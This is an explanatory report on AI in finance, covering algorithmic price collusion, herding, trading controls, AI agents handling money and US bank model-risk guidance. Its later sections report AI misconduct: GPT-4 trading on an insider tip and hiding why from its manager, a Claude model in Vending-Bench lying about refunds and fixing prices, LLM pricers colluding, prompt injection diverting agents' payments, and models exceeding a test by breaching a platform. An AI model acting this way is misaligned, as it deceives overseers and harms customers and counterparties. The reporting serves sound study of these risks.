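Knight could have found its fault by testing the old code. An algorithm that learns is harder to predict, because its behaviour depends on its experience as well as its code. Economists worry that such algorithms could learn to collude, which here means keeping profits above the competitive level at other people's expense.

Many of the studies use Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. The algorithm keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each action in each situation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random. After every round it updates one entry:

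new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the weight on the latest experience, and ρ is how much a pound next round is worth compared with a pound now.

Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price every round and earn the following profits.

| Seller's own price | Profit if the rival's price is high | Profit if the rival's price is low |
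| --- | --- | --- |
| High | £10 | £1 |
| Low | £14 | £4 |

In a single round, the low price is always better. But suppose both algorithms have come to charge the low price for one round whenever their last prices differed, and the high price otherwise. If ρ is 0.9, charging the high price for ever is worth £100 (£10 ÷ 0.1). A seller that undercuts earns £14 now, £4 in the next round and £10 a round after that. Its profits from the next round on are therefore worth £94 at the start of that round (£4 + 0.9 × £100).

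One algorithm's estimate for undercutting is £102, left over from an early phase when its rival chose prices at random. It undercuts, and the result gives a new value of £98.60 (£14 + 0.9 × £94). With α at 0.25, its estimate falls to about £101.15 (0.75 × £102 + 0.25 × £98.60). After four such rounds the estimate is below £100, so the algorithm goes back to the high price.

Undercutting stops being profitable because it gains £4 now but loses £6 in the next round, a loss worth £5.40 today. If the rival kept its price high anyway, undercutting would be worth £104 and the algorithm would keep undercutting. The algorithm needs only a record of the last prices and enough rounds to learn what tends to follow them, so it can learn to stop undercutting without any concept of a rival or a punishment.

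### Trading algorithms that learned to hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether unplanned collusion could arise in a securities market. They simulated a market with two speculators that knew what an asset was worth, other investors who didn't trade on that information, and a market maker that set the price. When the asset was worth more than its price, the speculators bought it, which raised the price for both. They could therefore earn more in total by colluding, which in this market means each trading less aggressively than it would if they were competing.

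Each speculator was a separate Q-learning algorithm that saw the asset's current value and its value and price in the previous round. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment and stopped a session only when the algorithms' strategies had stayed the same for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

With little random trading in the market, the algorithms earned about 10% more than competitive traders would, or about three-quarters of the extra profit available to a perfect cartel. To see what kept profits up, the researchers forced one algorithm to trade more aggressively for a single round. It earned more and the other earned less. In the next round both traded aggressively and did worse, and then they gradually returned to trading less aggressively. When the researchers removed the last price from the information the algorithms received, the extra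 profit disappeared. This is strong evidence that the extra profit depended on each algorithm reacting to the other's trades.

When there is a lot of random trading, an algorithm can infer little from the price about what the other speculator did, so this pattern can't develop. The algorithms still earned more than competitive traders, but for a different reason. Suppose large orders earn £12 on average and small ones £10, but the profit on large orders varies widely. If bad luck pulls the algorithm's estimate for large orders down to £8, it switches to small ones and rarely tries a large one again, so the estimate stays too low. If good luck pushes the estimate up to £16, the algorithm keeps placing large orders and the estimate soon falls back to £12. Lasting mistakes are therefore those that make large orders look worse than they are, much as a lender's lasting mistakes tend to be wrongful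 refusals. When both algorithms make this mistake, they both place small orders and profit from it. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

The difference matters for preventing collusion, because limiting what an algorithm can remember may stop it reacting to a rival, but the researchers warn that the same limit could make the second problem worse. In both cases, the extra profits generally shrank as the number of speculators rose to nine. When there was little random trading, the speculators' profits came from investors who didn't follow news about the asset's value. The researchers say these could include retail investors who trade on price charts.

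Competing market makers may also learn to keep the spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices, wider than competition would allow. They did so in a simulation by Cont and Xiong, described in *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024).

### Language models that set prices

A language model can set prices without millions of rounds of practice because it has already learned from a lot of text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds, each for a different firm selling similar products. Before each round, each copy received both firms' prices and its own firm's sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds, along with notes it had written for itself. The copies couldn't message each other, and their instructions didn't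 say that the competitor was a computer.

The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both told the model to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned cooperation. The first repeated the point about profit, while the second added that undercutting the competitor would usually increase sales. Prices and profits were above the competitive level with both, but they were higher with the first, where profits came close to those of a monopolist that owned both firms. A manager could easily write either version without realising that the wording would affect what customers pay.

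To find out why, the researchers searched the 88,419 sentences in the model's written plans. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and most of those were about avoiding one. When the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the model set substantially higher prices. So concern about price wars can raise prices, but the plans mentioned them so rarely that this is probably not the whole explanation.

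Fish and colleagues did their original runs in December 2023 and January 2024. But in an August 2026 version of the paper, they report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found a different form of cooperation, in which language models selling several products divided the market between them.

These experiments involve ordinary goods, not shares or loans. A lender or insurer could also let a language model set its prices, but the firm might not see its rivals' quotes for each customer, which would make them harder to react to.

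### Do the simulations apply to real markets?

A common objection is that learning takes too long. At one trade a second, 20 million rounds would take about 230 days and 50 billion nearly 1,600 years. At a thousand trades a second, they would take under six hours and about 19 months, but the market would have to stay much the same throughout.

Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train algorithms in simulated markets before using them to trade. That addresses the time the algorithms need to learn, but in the experiments they learned by trading against each other. Two hedge funds that train separately would each use their own simulated opponents, so their algorithms might not react to each other in a real market as the algorithms in the experiments did.

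Newer methods also learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that two sellers using a more modern learning algorithm could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, or about five weeks at one price change a minute. In 36% of the simulations, the algorithms had learned punishments strong enough to make a one-round price cut unprofitable. Together with the language-model results, this makes the objection that algorithms take too long to learn to collude much weaker than it was a few years ago.

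Simplification is a more serious problem. Frick's two sellers are identical, their costs never change, and demand never varies randomly. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, notes that some earlier results with Q-learning didn't hold when noise was added, and that algorithms that experiment more may find it harder to collude. Newer studies partly address this. The simulated securities market includes random trading, and the language models' prices stayed high when the researchers added noise or made the firms different. But real firms also face new competitors and sudden news, and their engineers regularly replace the algorithms.

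Another dispute is over the word "collusion". Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that it means a secret agreement, while the Wharton paper describes behaviour with no agreement or intent. He has a point about ordinary usage, and the word fits the second mechanism especially badly because the algorithms there don't respond to each other. But investors on the other side of the trades lose the same amount of money whatever the behaviour is called.

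Dou and colleagues found that trading algorithms sustained their profits "without agreement, communication, or intent". This matters in law because American competition enforcement looks mainly for communication or shared intent. Firms may still have to explain their algorithms' behaviour. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

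There is little evidence from real businesses. According to Fish and colleagues, a 2026 study by Adams and others found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. Collusion would have this effect, but a firm that understands its customers better could also raise its markups without colluding. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) similarly criticises some earlier studies for being unable to separate the effect of better pricing models from that of collusive strategies.

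None of these studies shows learning algorithms colluding in a real securities market. Researchers found collusion in simulations, where they could calculate the competitive profit and compare it with what the algorithms earned. Traders and regulators can't observe the competitive profit in a real market, so they could miss collusion if it happened, but that isn't evidence that it is happening.

### When sensible models sell together

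Trading algorithms can also cause harm without learning from each other. In herding, many firms make the same trade at the same time, which moves the price much further than if they acted separately.

Suppose ten funds hold the same bonds, and each has a model that sells when it detects a high risk of loss. Each model raises a false alarm on 5% of trading days. If the false alarms are independent, five or more funds will sell by mistake on the same day about once in 16,000 trading days, or roughly once every 60 years. If all ten funds buy their risk estimate from the same supplier, they will all sell by mistake on the same day about a dozen times a year. Each fund would measure the same 5% false alarm rate in both cases, so no fund could discover the danger by testing only its own model.

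*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that the argument for why naive traders can together produce sensible prices assumes that their errors are independent. Algorithms trained on similar data, or running the same underlying model, may make the same errors.

Funds with different models can herd too, because they all react to the price. If one fund sells and the price falls by 2%, a second fund that limits its losses to 2% will sell as well. Its sales may push the price down far enough to reach a third fund's limit. Limits that are prudent for each fund can together turn a small fall into a large one.

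Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, argues that the risk to the financial system depends more on how varied the models are, how directly they can act and how many firms share a supplier than on how intelligent the models are. This seems right, but the argument rests on a conceptual framework, and Gong says the paper's small test on public data doesn't validate the full model.

The closest real example dates from August 2007, before today's AI, when several American hedge funds that used similar statistical strategies lost heavily within a few days. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later suggested that at least one large fund had sold in a hurry, which moved prices against the others and led them to sell too. They inferred this from market prices, because funds keep their trades private. Their explanation suggests that herding by quantitative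 models is a real possibility, but not that AI has made it more likely.

### Limits and kill switches

In addition to the general rules on testing models, trading firms have two controls that act directly on orders. A pre-trade limit automatically blocks an order before it reaches the market if, for example, the order is too large or would take the firm past its maximum position. A kill switch stops an algorithm from trading and cancels its unfilled orders.

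The US SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, already applied to Knight when Power Peg came back into use. The rule requires brokers to have controls designed to block orders that exceed set credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year. The rule also covers orders that brokers send for customers, which would include orders from a retail customer's trading agent.

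The SEC found that several of Knight's systems checked orders before they reached SMARS, but nothing compared the number of orders that went into SMARS with the number that came out. Knight also capped the price of its orders, but the cap didn't apply to orders that customers sent before the market opened, such as the 212 involved in the incident. The SEC criticised Knight for having no procedure to halt SMARS and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

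EU law is more specific about both controls. Since January 2018, a regulation on algorithmic trading under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, has required firms to limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send to an exchange. Firms must also be able to cancel all their waiting orders at once. Their systems must disable an algorithm after a set number of repeated trades until a member of staff turns it back on, a requirement that would have suited Knight's case particularly well.

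These controls are much better at stopping runaway orders than the other failures.

| Failure | Pre-trade limits | Kill switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runaway orders, as at Knight | Stop them within seconds, if linked to the firm's total position | Stops new orders once someone uses it, but the firm keeps what it has already bought |
| Learned collusion | No effect, because each order looks normal | No effect unless someone already suspects the algorithm |
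| Herding | Cap what each firm can sell in a given time, but not the total | Stops one firm's sales, but may also remove a buyer |

A kill switch also works only if someone is willing to use it. Switching off a healthy system loses money and annoys customers, so staff may spend the first few minutes looking for a less drastic fix, as Knight's staff did. An automatic limit avoids that delay, but it has to be loose enough to allow normal trading on a busy day.

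A control on the whole market is more useful against herding. Exchanges can pause trading in a share after a sharp move, which gives buyers time to arrive and firms time to check their models. A pause can't help if the models keep selling when trading resumes.

Collusion would need a different kind of check. Dou and colleagues detected one form of it in their simulation by forcing one algorithm to trade aggressively and watching how the other responded. A trading firm could run the same experiment with two copies of its own algorithm. This would show whether the algorithm can learn to punish a competitor, but not whether it does so against other firms' algorithms, which those firms have good reason to keep secret.

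## What do AI agents do when they handle money?

An AI agent can pay a bill or buy shares after reading an instruction in ordinary English. The user rarely spells out the payee, the amount and every condition, so the agent has to fill in the rest and can get it wrong. In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger tokens worth hundreds of thousands of dollars instead of about $300 worth. That October, several American banks said they were keeping outside agents out of customers' accounts, though nobody has confirmed that a bank customer lost money because of one.

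### From a sentence to a payment

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Pay the plumber what we owe him." The language model behind the agent only produces text, so developers connect it to tools, which are ordinary programs that can search email, read a bank balance or send a payment. The model receives the instruction and a list of the tools. It writes a request to search the user's email for an invoice, a program runs the search, and the model receives the result as more text. After a few more rounds, the model writes a request with an account number and an amount, and a payment program sends the money.

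The payment program can reject an account number with a missing digit, but it can't check what the user owes. If an $840 invoice has a note at the bottom about a $200 deposit already paid, the agent may send $840 instead of $640. It may also misread the instruction and pay last year's plumber.

A fraudster can also interfere, because the model receives the user's instruction and the plumber's invoice as one stretch of text and has no fully reliable way to distinguish commands from information. The fraudster could hide an instruction in the invoice, in white letters on a white background, to pay a different account. This is called prompt injection.

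Agents may also take steps that nobody requested. An agent asked to look into a strange charge might cancel the card, because that is a plausible next step after finding fraud.

Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 90% of the time, if the errors are independent.

### Lobstar Wilde

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, launched an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde in February 2026 using OpenClaw, a framework for running agents. He gave it $50,000 in cryptocurrency and its own X account, and told it to make no mistakes, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. Strangers created a cryptocurrency named after the agent and put 5% of the tokens in its wallet. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and giving them to people who begged for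 money on X.

On 22 February, a user asked an AI agent for 4 SOL (about $320) to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 of tokens and then sent the user everything in its wallet, more than 50 million tokens.

Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explained the error in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent's previous session had crashed because a tool's name exceeded a 200-character limit. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts to disk when a session gets too long, but a crash doesn't trigger that step. The files describing the agent's personality and tools survived, but the information that the agent already owned 5% of the tokens was only in the lost session.

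Pash started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. The agent picked up its habit of giving tokens away, but not how many it already held. When it checked its balance after the purchase, it treated the whole balance as the tokens it had just bought. At the time, $300 bought roughly 36,000 tokens, so it sent over 1,400 times the right number. It could have found the right number by subtracting its balance before the purchase from its balance afterward.

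According to Pash, the agent chose a normal sum to give away and then miscounted its tokens. His account doesn't support the version from the comparison site Finder, in an article carried by Boston 25 News, that the agent misread a plain-language instruction. Pash first suspected prompt injection but concluded that it wasn't the cause. Public transaction records confirm the transfer, but his is the only account of what happened inside the system.

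The size of the loss depends on how one values the tokens. The agent put it at about a quarter of a million dollars, according to Finder, while Pash said $450,000 and SolanaFloor $441,000. The recipient reportedly got only about $40,000 when he sold all the tokens within fifteen minutes, probably because there were too few buyers. The publicity then increased trading in the token, which generated fees for the agent's wallet. Pash wrote that the wallet soon held over $300,000, so he may have come out ahead, though only by luck.

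Pash learned of the mistake when people on X started tagging him. They could see it because the agent's posts and payments were public. Outsiders would not see a mistaken payment from an ordinary bank account.

### What the banks reported in October 2026

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* (Axios, 22 October) that major American banks were detecting unauthorised third-party agents inside customer accounts. Her unnamed sources said customers had generally given the agents permission and their login details, which goes against most banks' rules. They also said some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of users' instructions.

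The claim about independent actions is the most alarming part of the report, but it has weak support. According to the same sources, many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity, so they would struggle to know that an agent had acted on its own. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* gives one example from Mills, of an agent that called a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder. She told CBS that the agents weren't hacking or draining accounts and were largely following users' instructions.

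In a separate report the same day, Reuters cited two people familiar with the situation who confirmed that banks were blocking outside agents, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. A banking source also told Reuters that activity isn't automatically unauthorised if the customer chose to share the login details. Reuters did not independently confirm that agents had exceeded their instructions. That claim came from Axios, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

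A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". CBS reports that the bank more broadly denied seeing any unauthorised agent activity. Unnamed sources said the bank had begun blocking outside agents anyway. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) describes the positions of four other firms.

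| Firm | Position on outside agents | What customers can still use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JPMorgan Chase | Does not let them log in with customers' details | Read-only data through providers such as Plaid |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents | Read-only connections, in development |
| Citigroup | Does not let them log in or make transactions | Limited read-only access through certain providers |
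| Wells Fargo | No outright block, but new terms from 24 November | Agents, at the customer's own risk |

Only Schwab gave a figure. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said it blocks "tens and twenties" of logins a week from the best-known agents, according to IBTimes UK. That is very few for a broker with tens of millions of accounts, and Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) quotes him as saying "it's not many". A blocked login doesn't show that an agent was about to do anything its user didn't want.

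Neither Axios nor Reuters counted the affected accounts or confirmed that any customer had lost money. This is only weak evidence that nobody did, because a bank that can't tell an agent from its customer may record an agent's mistaken payment as the customer's own. The banks seem to have noticed the agents on their own, and there is no sign that customer complaints alerted them.

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could move household savings from current accounts that pay around 0.1% to alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, the customer would earn at least $330 a year instead of $10. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year. An agent that moved the money would be doing what its user intended, so the banks' security worries, though reasonable, don't fully explain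 the policy.

### Experiments with simulated money

Simulations give a clearer view of what an agent does, because researchers control its instructions and can repeat the same situation many times.

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, describes an early example. OpenAI's GPT-4 played a stock trader at an invented firm. Its manager emailed it that the firm was doing badly and needed a better quarter. A colleague then passed on advance news of a merger, while acknowledging that management disapproved of insider trading. GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three-quarters of runs. When it reported the trade to its manager, it hid the real reason about nine times in ten. Instructions that strongly discouraged insider trading made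 it much rarer but did not eliminate it.

*Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), by Claudia Biancotti and colleagues at the Bank of Italy, is named after the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The researchers had nine language models play the chief executive of a financial firm that could misuse customers' assets to repay its debts. The models differed widely in how likely they were to do it. The researchers also varied conditions such as the chief executive's attitude to risk, the expected profit and the regulatory environment. These changes generally shifted the models' choices in the direction economic theory predicts, but by different amounts in each model. A bank therefore can't assume that a safeguard tested on one model will work as well on another.

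*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market where customers' agents bought from agents that represented businesses. Some of the businesses used hostile text, known as prompt injection, to manipulate the customers' agents. Under the strongest attacks, GPT-4o and two smaller models sent all their payments to the malicious businesses, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted.

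In Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, turned $500 into about $8,000 on average. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and among other things it falsely told customers that it had refunded them. In a version with competing machines, it also fixed prices with its rivals. This resembles the wrong-target problem from the first section, because the balance was a poor measure of what a decent business owner would want. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6 and may behave differently.

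These experiments show that a model can do such things and which instructions make them more or less likely, but not how often they happen in real use. In the insider-trading experiment, GPT-4 received an illegal tip in every run. If one real trading session in 10,000 included such a tip, the same tendency would lead to about one illegal trade in 13,000 sessions. A real firm would also have compliance checks that the simulation lacked. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and might be more or less careful when the money is real.

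An agent that makes a wrong payment in 1% of tasks still has about a 5% chance of making none in 300 simulated tasks, so a test that finds no wrong payments doesn't rule them out.

Agents have also exceeded their task outside simulations. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But those models were taking a test of hacking ability, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an assistant will mishandle a household's bills.

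### Who bears the loss under the contract?

Finder compared the terms of five American platforms that offer trading agents to retail customers. All five leave the risk of a bad investment decision with the customer, but their safeguards differ.

| Platform | Main safeguards |
| --- | --- |
| Robinhood | Separate account for the agent and a notification of each trade |
| Public | Customer approves each agent before it starts |
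| SoFi | Customer sets the trading rules and can test them on past data |
| Coinbase for Agents | Separate sub-account, with caps on capital and trade size |
| Webull | Agent connects to the main account, with no separate one described |

Investor-protection insurance doesn't cover losses from an agent's mistaken trades. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash, when a brokerage fails and customers' assets are missing. If an agent at a solvent broker buys the wrong share and the price halves, neither condition is met.

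In June 2026, the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC who is accountable when an agent makes the decision. Finder found no public reply. American guidance on banks' models excludes agents, so it does not cover this question either.

Banks have put similar terms in their contracts. Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2026), updated in November, makes customers solely responsible for an outside agent's instructions. Citi will treat these as authorised "even if they exceed or otherwise conflict with any prompts" the customer gave. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* for its website make users responsible if an agent misinterprets their instructions or exceeds its authority.

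*Bankerna*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, reports that Wells Fargo's new terms go further, requiring customers to withdraw an agent's authority in time, keep proof that they did so and show it to the bank on request. Customers remain liable until they notify the bank. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what would happen if a customer could prove they had told the agent to stop but it carried on.

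Citi's changes don't apply to its own AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. The exemption is fair, since Citi can test and restrict the tools it deploys. It also gives customers a reason to prefer the bank's assistant to a competitor's.

### How far federal law overrides the contract

*Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Black Enterprise, 2026) notes that the banks' warnings don't automatically override federal consumer protection. The main law, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, and a contract can't waive the rights it gives them. Regulation E implements the Act. If a thief uses a stolen card or password, a customer who tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. Reporting later can raise that limit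 to $500, and the loss can be unlimited if the customer doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it.

This protection is weakest for an agent's ordinary mistakes. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or password to, until the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. Until then, under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable if a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority they were given.

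If a court treated an agent like that co-worker, the customer whose agent paid the plumber $840 instead of $640 would have no claim against the bank for the extra $200, though the plumber might return it. Citi's clause may therefore add little to existing law for such mistakes. But a court might not accept the comparison, because the regulation refers to a "person" and software isn't one. It might instead look at the company that runs the agent, or treat the agent as a tool that the customer used.

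The customer has a much stronger case if a criminal steals the password from the AI company. The customer never gave the criminal the password, so the transfer is probably unauthorised and the federal limits should apply. Citi's terms make the customer liable for this loss as well, according to Realtid, which cites TechCrunch. This term looks the least likely of the new ones to survive a challenge.

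Prompt injection falls between these cases. The customer gave the agent the password, but a fraudster who never had it chose where the money went. It is unclear which rule a court would apply. According to the National Law Review article, regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions and indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

The Act also requires banks to investigate errors that consumers report, and to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. For transfers the Act covers, Citi therefore can't rely on its clause disclaiming any obligation to investigate an agent's authority. Wells Fargo may also be unable to demand proof that a customer has withdrawn an agent's authority, because under Regulation E the customer only has to notify the bank to end their liability for the agent's later transfers.

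Regulation E generally doesn't cover wire transfers, business accounts or purchases of securities, so a small firm whose agent wires money to the wrong supplier depends mostly on state law and its contract. Pash had even less protection, because no bank handled the transfer from his agent's wallet to the stranger.

### Read-only access, spending limits and approval

Read-only access prevents unintended payments most reliably, because the bank's system rejects any instruction to move money. Axios reports that most banks already allow read-only access or are moving towards it. Schwab plans to connect outside agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI applications to other systems. IBTimes UK points out that the protocol doesn't by itself make a connection read-only, so the protection depends on the permissions Schwab sets.

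Read-only access prevents an agent from making payments, even ones the customer wants. It also leaves some risks, because the agent can misread a balance and give bad advice, or an attacker can use hostile text to trick it into revealing the customer's finances. Customers also may not have a firm right to give an agent this access. A 2024 US federal rule would have required banks to share data with services their customers authorise, but a court blocked its enforcement and the regulator is reconsidering it.

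A spending limit lets the agent act but caps the damage. The bank's or wallet's software has to enforce the limit, because an agent can fail to follow an instruction to stay under it. Pash's agent was told to make no mistakes but still miscounted. A $500 cap on each transfer would have blocked its gift despite the miscount.

A cap on each payment doesn't limit the total loss if the agent can keep making payments. With a $100 cap and no daily limit, 50 mistaken payments would cost $5,000. Giving the agent a separate account, as at Robinhood or Coinbase, limits the total loss to its balance. But the balance can grow without the owner adding anything, as it did when Lobstar Wilde, which started with $50,000, received tokens worth far more from strangers. Limits also don't prevent small errors, such as paying the wrong plumber $84.

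Having a person approve each payment can catch those errors. According to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC on 14 October that the bank was working with AI providers to make sure a human authorises money leaving an account. Whether this works depends partly on what the person sees. If Lobstar Wilde had asked Pash to approve "a $300 gift", he would probably have agreed. The request should come from the payment system and show the actual payee and value. In this case, it would have shown a stranger and about $441,000.

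People also stop reading requests that are nearly always correct. If a customer approves 40 payments a month and one in 200 is wrong, a mistake will come up about once every five months. By then they may be approving payments out of habit, and their approval will make it harder to argue that the mistaken payment was unauthorised.

A sensible compromise for most households would be to let the agent make small payments to existing payees within a daily limit, and to require approval for larger payments or new payees. The bank should record the payments it blocks, since each could be a near-miss (a failure that was stopped or happened to cause no harm).

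None of these restrictions works if the agent logs in with the customer's own password, because the bank then gives it the same permissions as the customer. JPMorgan Chase's website terms require agents to label their traffic and to answer truthfully when asked whether they are human. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy so that its own agents can identify themselves. Such rules depend on developers being honest, because a fraudster's agent can claim to be the customer.

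## What do regulators require of banks and insurers?

Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all expect banks and insurers to test their models, monitor how they perform and take responsibility for the results. The regulators differ mainly in whether a firm that fails to do this breaks a rule. The main American guidance for banks is not binding and leaves out agents and generative AI, which produces text and other content. The EU has binding duties for some uses of AI, but they start only in December 2027. British regulators rely on rules that apply whatever technology a firm uses.

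### The 2011 guidance for American banks

Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on model risk management, a bank's procedures for listing, testing, approving and monitoring its models. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter.

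SR 11-7 defined a model as any quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates. The agencies expected banks to keep a list of their models, have independent people validate them and review each one at least once a year. They also expected "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, don't depend on its success and have enough influence to get it changed. If the head of sales can launch a credit model even though a validator found that it underestimates defaults, the bank lacks effective challenge.

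### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the shorter SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk describes it as more principles-based. The new guidance still includes effective challenge, validation and monitoring, but it covers fewer systems and fewer banks.

The agencies now define a model as a "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. They exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. Suppose a bank refuses any applicant who has missed three payments in the past year. That rule may still count as part of a model if an analyst derived it from default statistics, but not if a manager chose the number three because it sounded prudent, even though the bank refuses the same applicants in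 both cases.

The exclusion is reasonable in that many of the usual tests compare predictions with outcomes, and a fixed rule makes no predictions. But fixed rules and ordinary code can still do a lot of harm, as Knight's forgotten order-splitting program did, so a bank needs another process to catch faults in them.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Fewer than a hundred of the country's roughly 4,000 banks are that large, but they hold most of the industry's assets. The guidance may also be relevant to a smaller bank that uses many complex models or does business unusual for a community bank. A bank that lends nationwide through a platform like Upstart might be an example.

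SR 26-2 also gives more weight to materiality, which depends on how much of the bank's business relies on a model and what the bank uses it for. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may only need to identify the model, monitor it and watch for changes that would make it material. Material models need much closer oversight. This lets a bank focus its validators on the models whose errors would do the most harm.

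The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences and measure exposure by factors such as portfolio size, which can miss harm to customers. Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets uses a model for its small loans and has 40,000 of them at $1,250 each. The loans total $50 million, or 0.1% of its assets, so the bank might reasonably call the model immaterial. If the model wrongly refuses 2,000 people who would each have earned the bank $100, the bank loses $200,000 and may never notice, but those people have to borrow elsewhere or go without.

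The guidance is not enforceable. The agencies wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but added in a footnote that they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its credit model therefore has to show that the omission was unsafe or illegal, which is harder before the model has done any damage.

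Within its scope, SR 26-2 covers most of the failures in the first section. Banks should begin with a clear statement of a model's purpose, which helps expose a wrong target. They should also monitor models for the effects of changes in customers, products and markets, which cause drift. The agencies warn that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if staff misuse it. They also advise banks to consider their models together, because several may rely on the same data or assumptions and go wrong at once, though a bank can do this only for its own models.

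The principles also apply to models from vendors. The agencies accept that a vendor may keep its code and data secret, but they still advise banks to validate the product and compare its results with actual outcomes. They also propose to relax their separate guidance on suppliers. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*, the agencies argue that banks applied the 2023 version too broadly and treated its examples as requirements. Under the proposal, open for comment until 16 November 2026, a bank could accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical or the bank has few alternative suppliers. This is realistic, since a small bank can't make a large software company reveal its code, but it means a bank may knowingly rely on a model it can't fully check.

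### Generative AI and agents at American banks

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies say a bank's general risk management and governance should determine the controls on these systems. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a conventional model but uses a language model to extract their income from bank statements. The bank has detailed guidance for the scoring model and hardly any for the language model, even though a misread income changes the score.

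In April, the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but they do not appear to have done so by late November 2026. The FDIC has published a different request about how it examines banks' technology. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the agency wants to know how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from properly controlled experiments.

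Examiners at all three agencies have nevertheless been questioning banks about the limits they place on AI agents, how they track what agents do and how they can shut them down, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Khaleej Times in October. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the agencies declined to comment.

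On 4 November, the OCC published a framework to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents. It uses the term "super intelligence", which the federal government adopted for AI under an executive order of 29 September. The new name doesn't mean the framework covers more advanced systems than those in this section.

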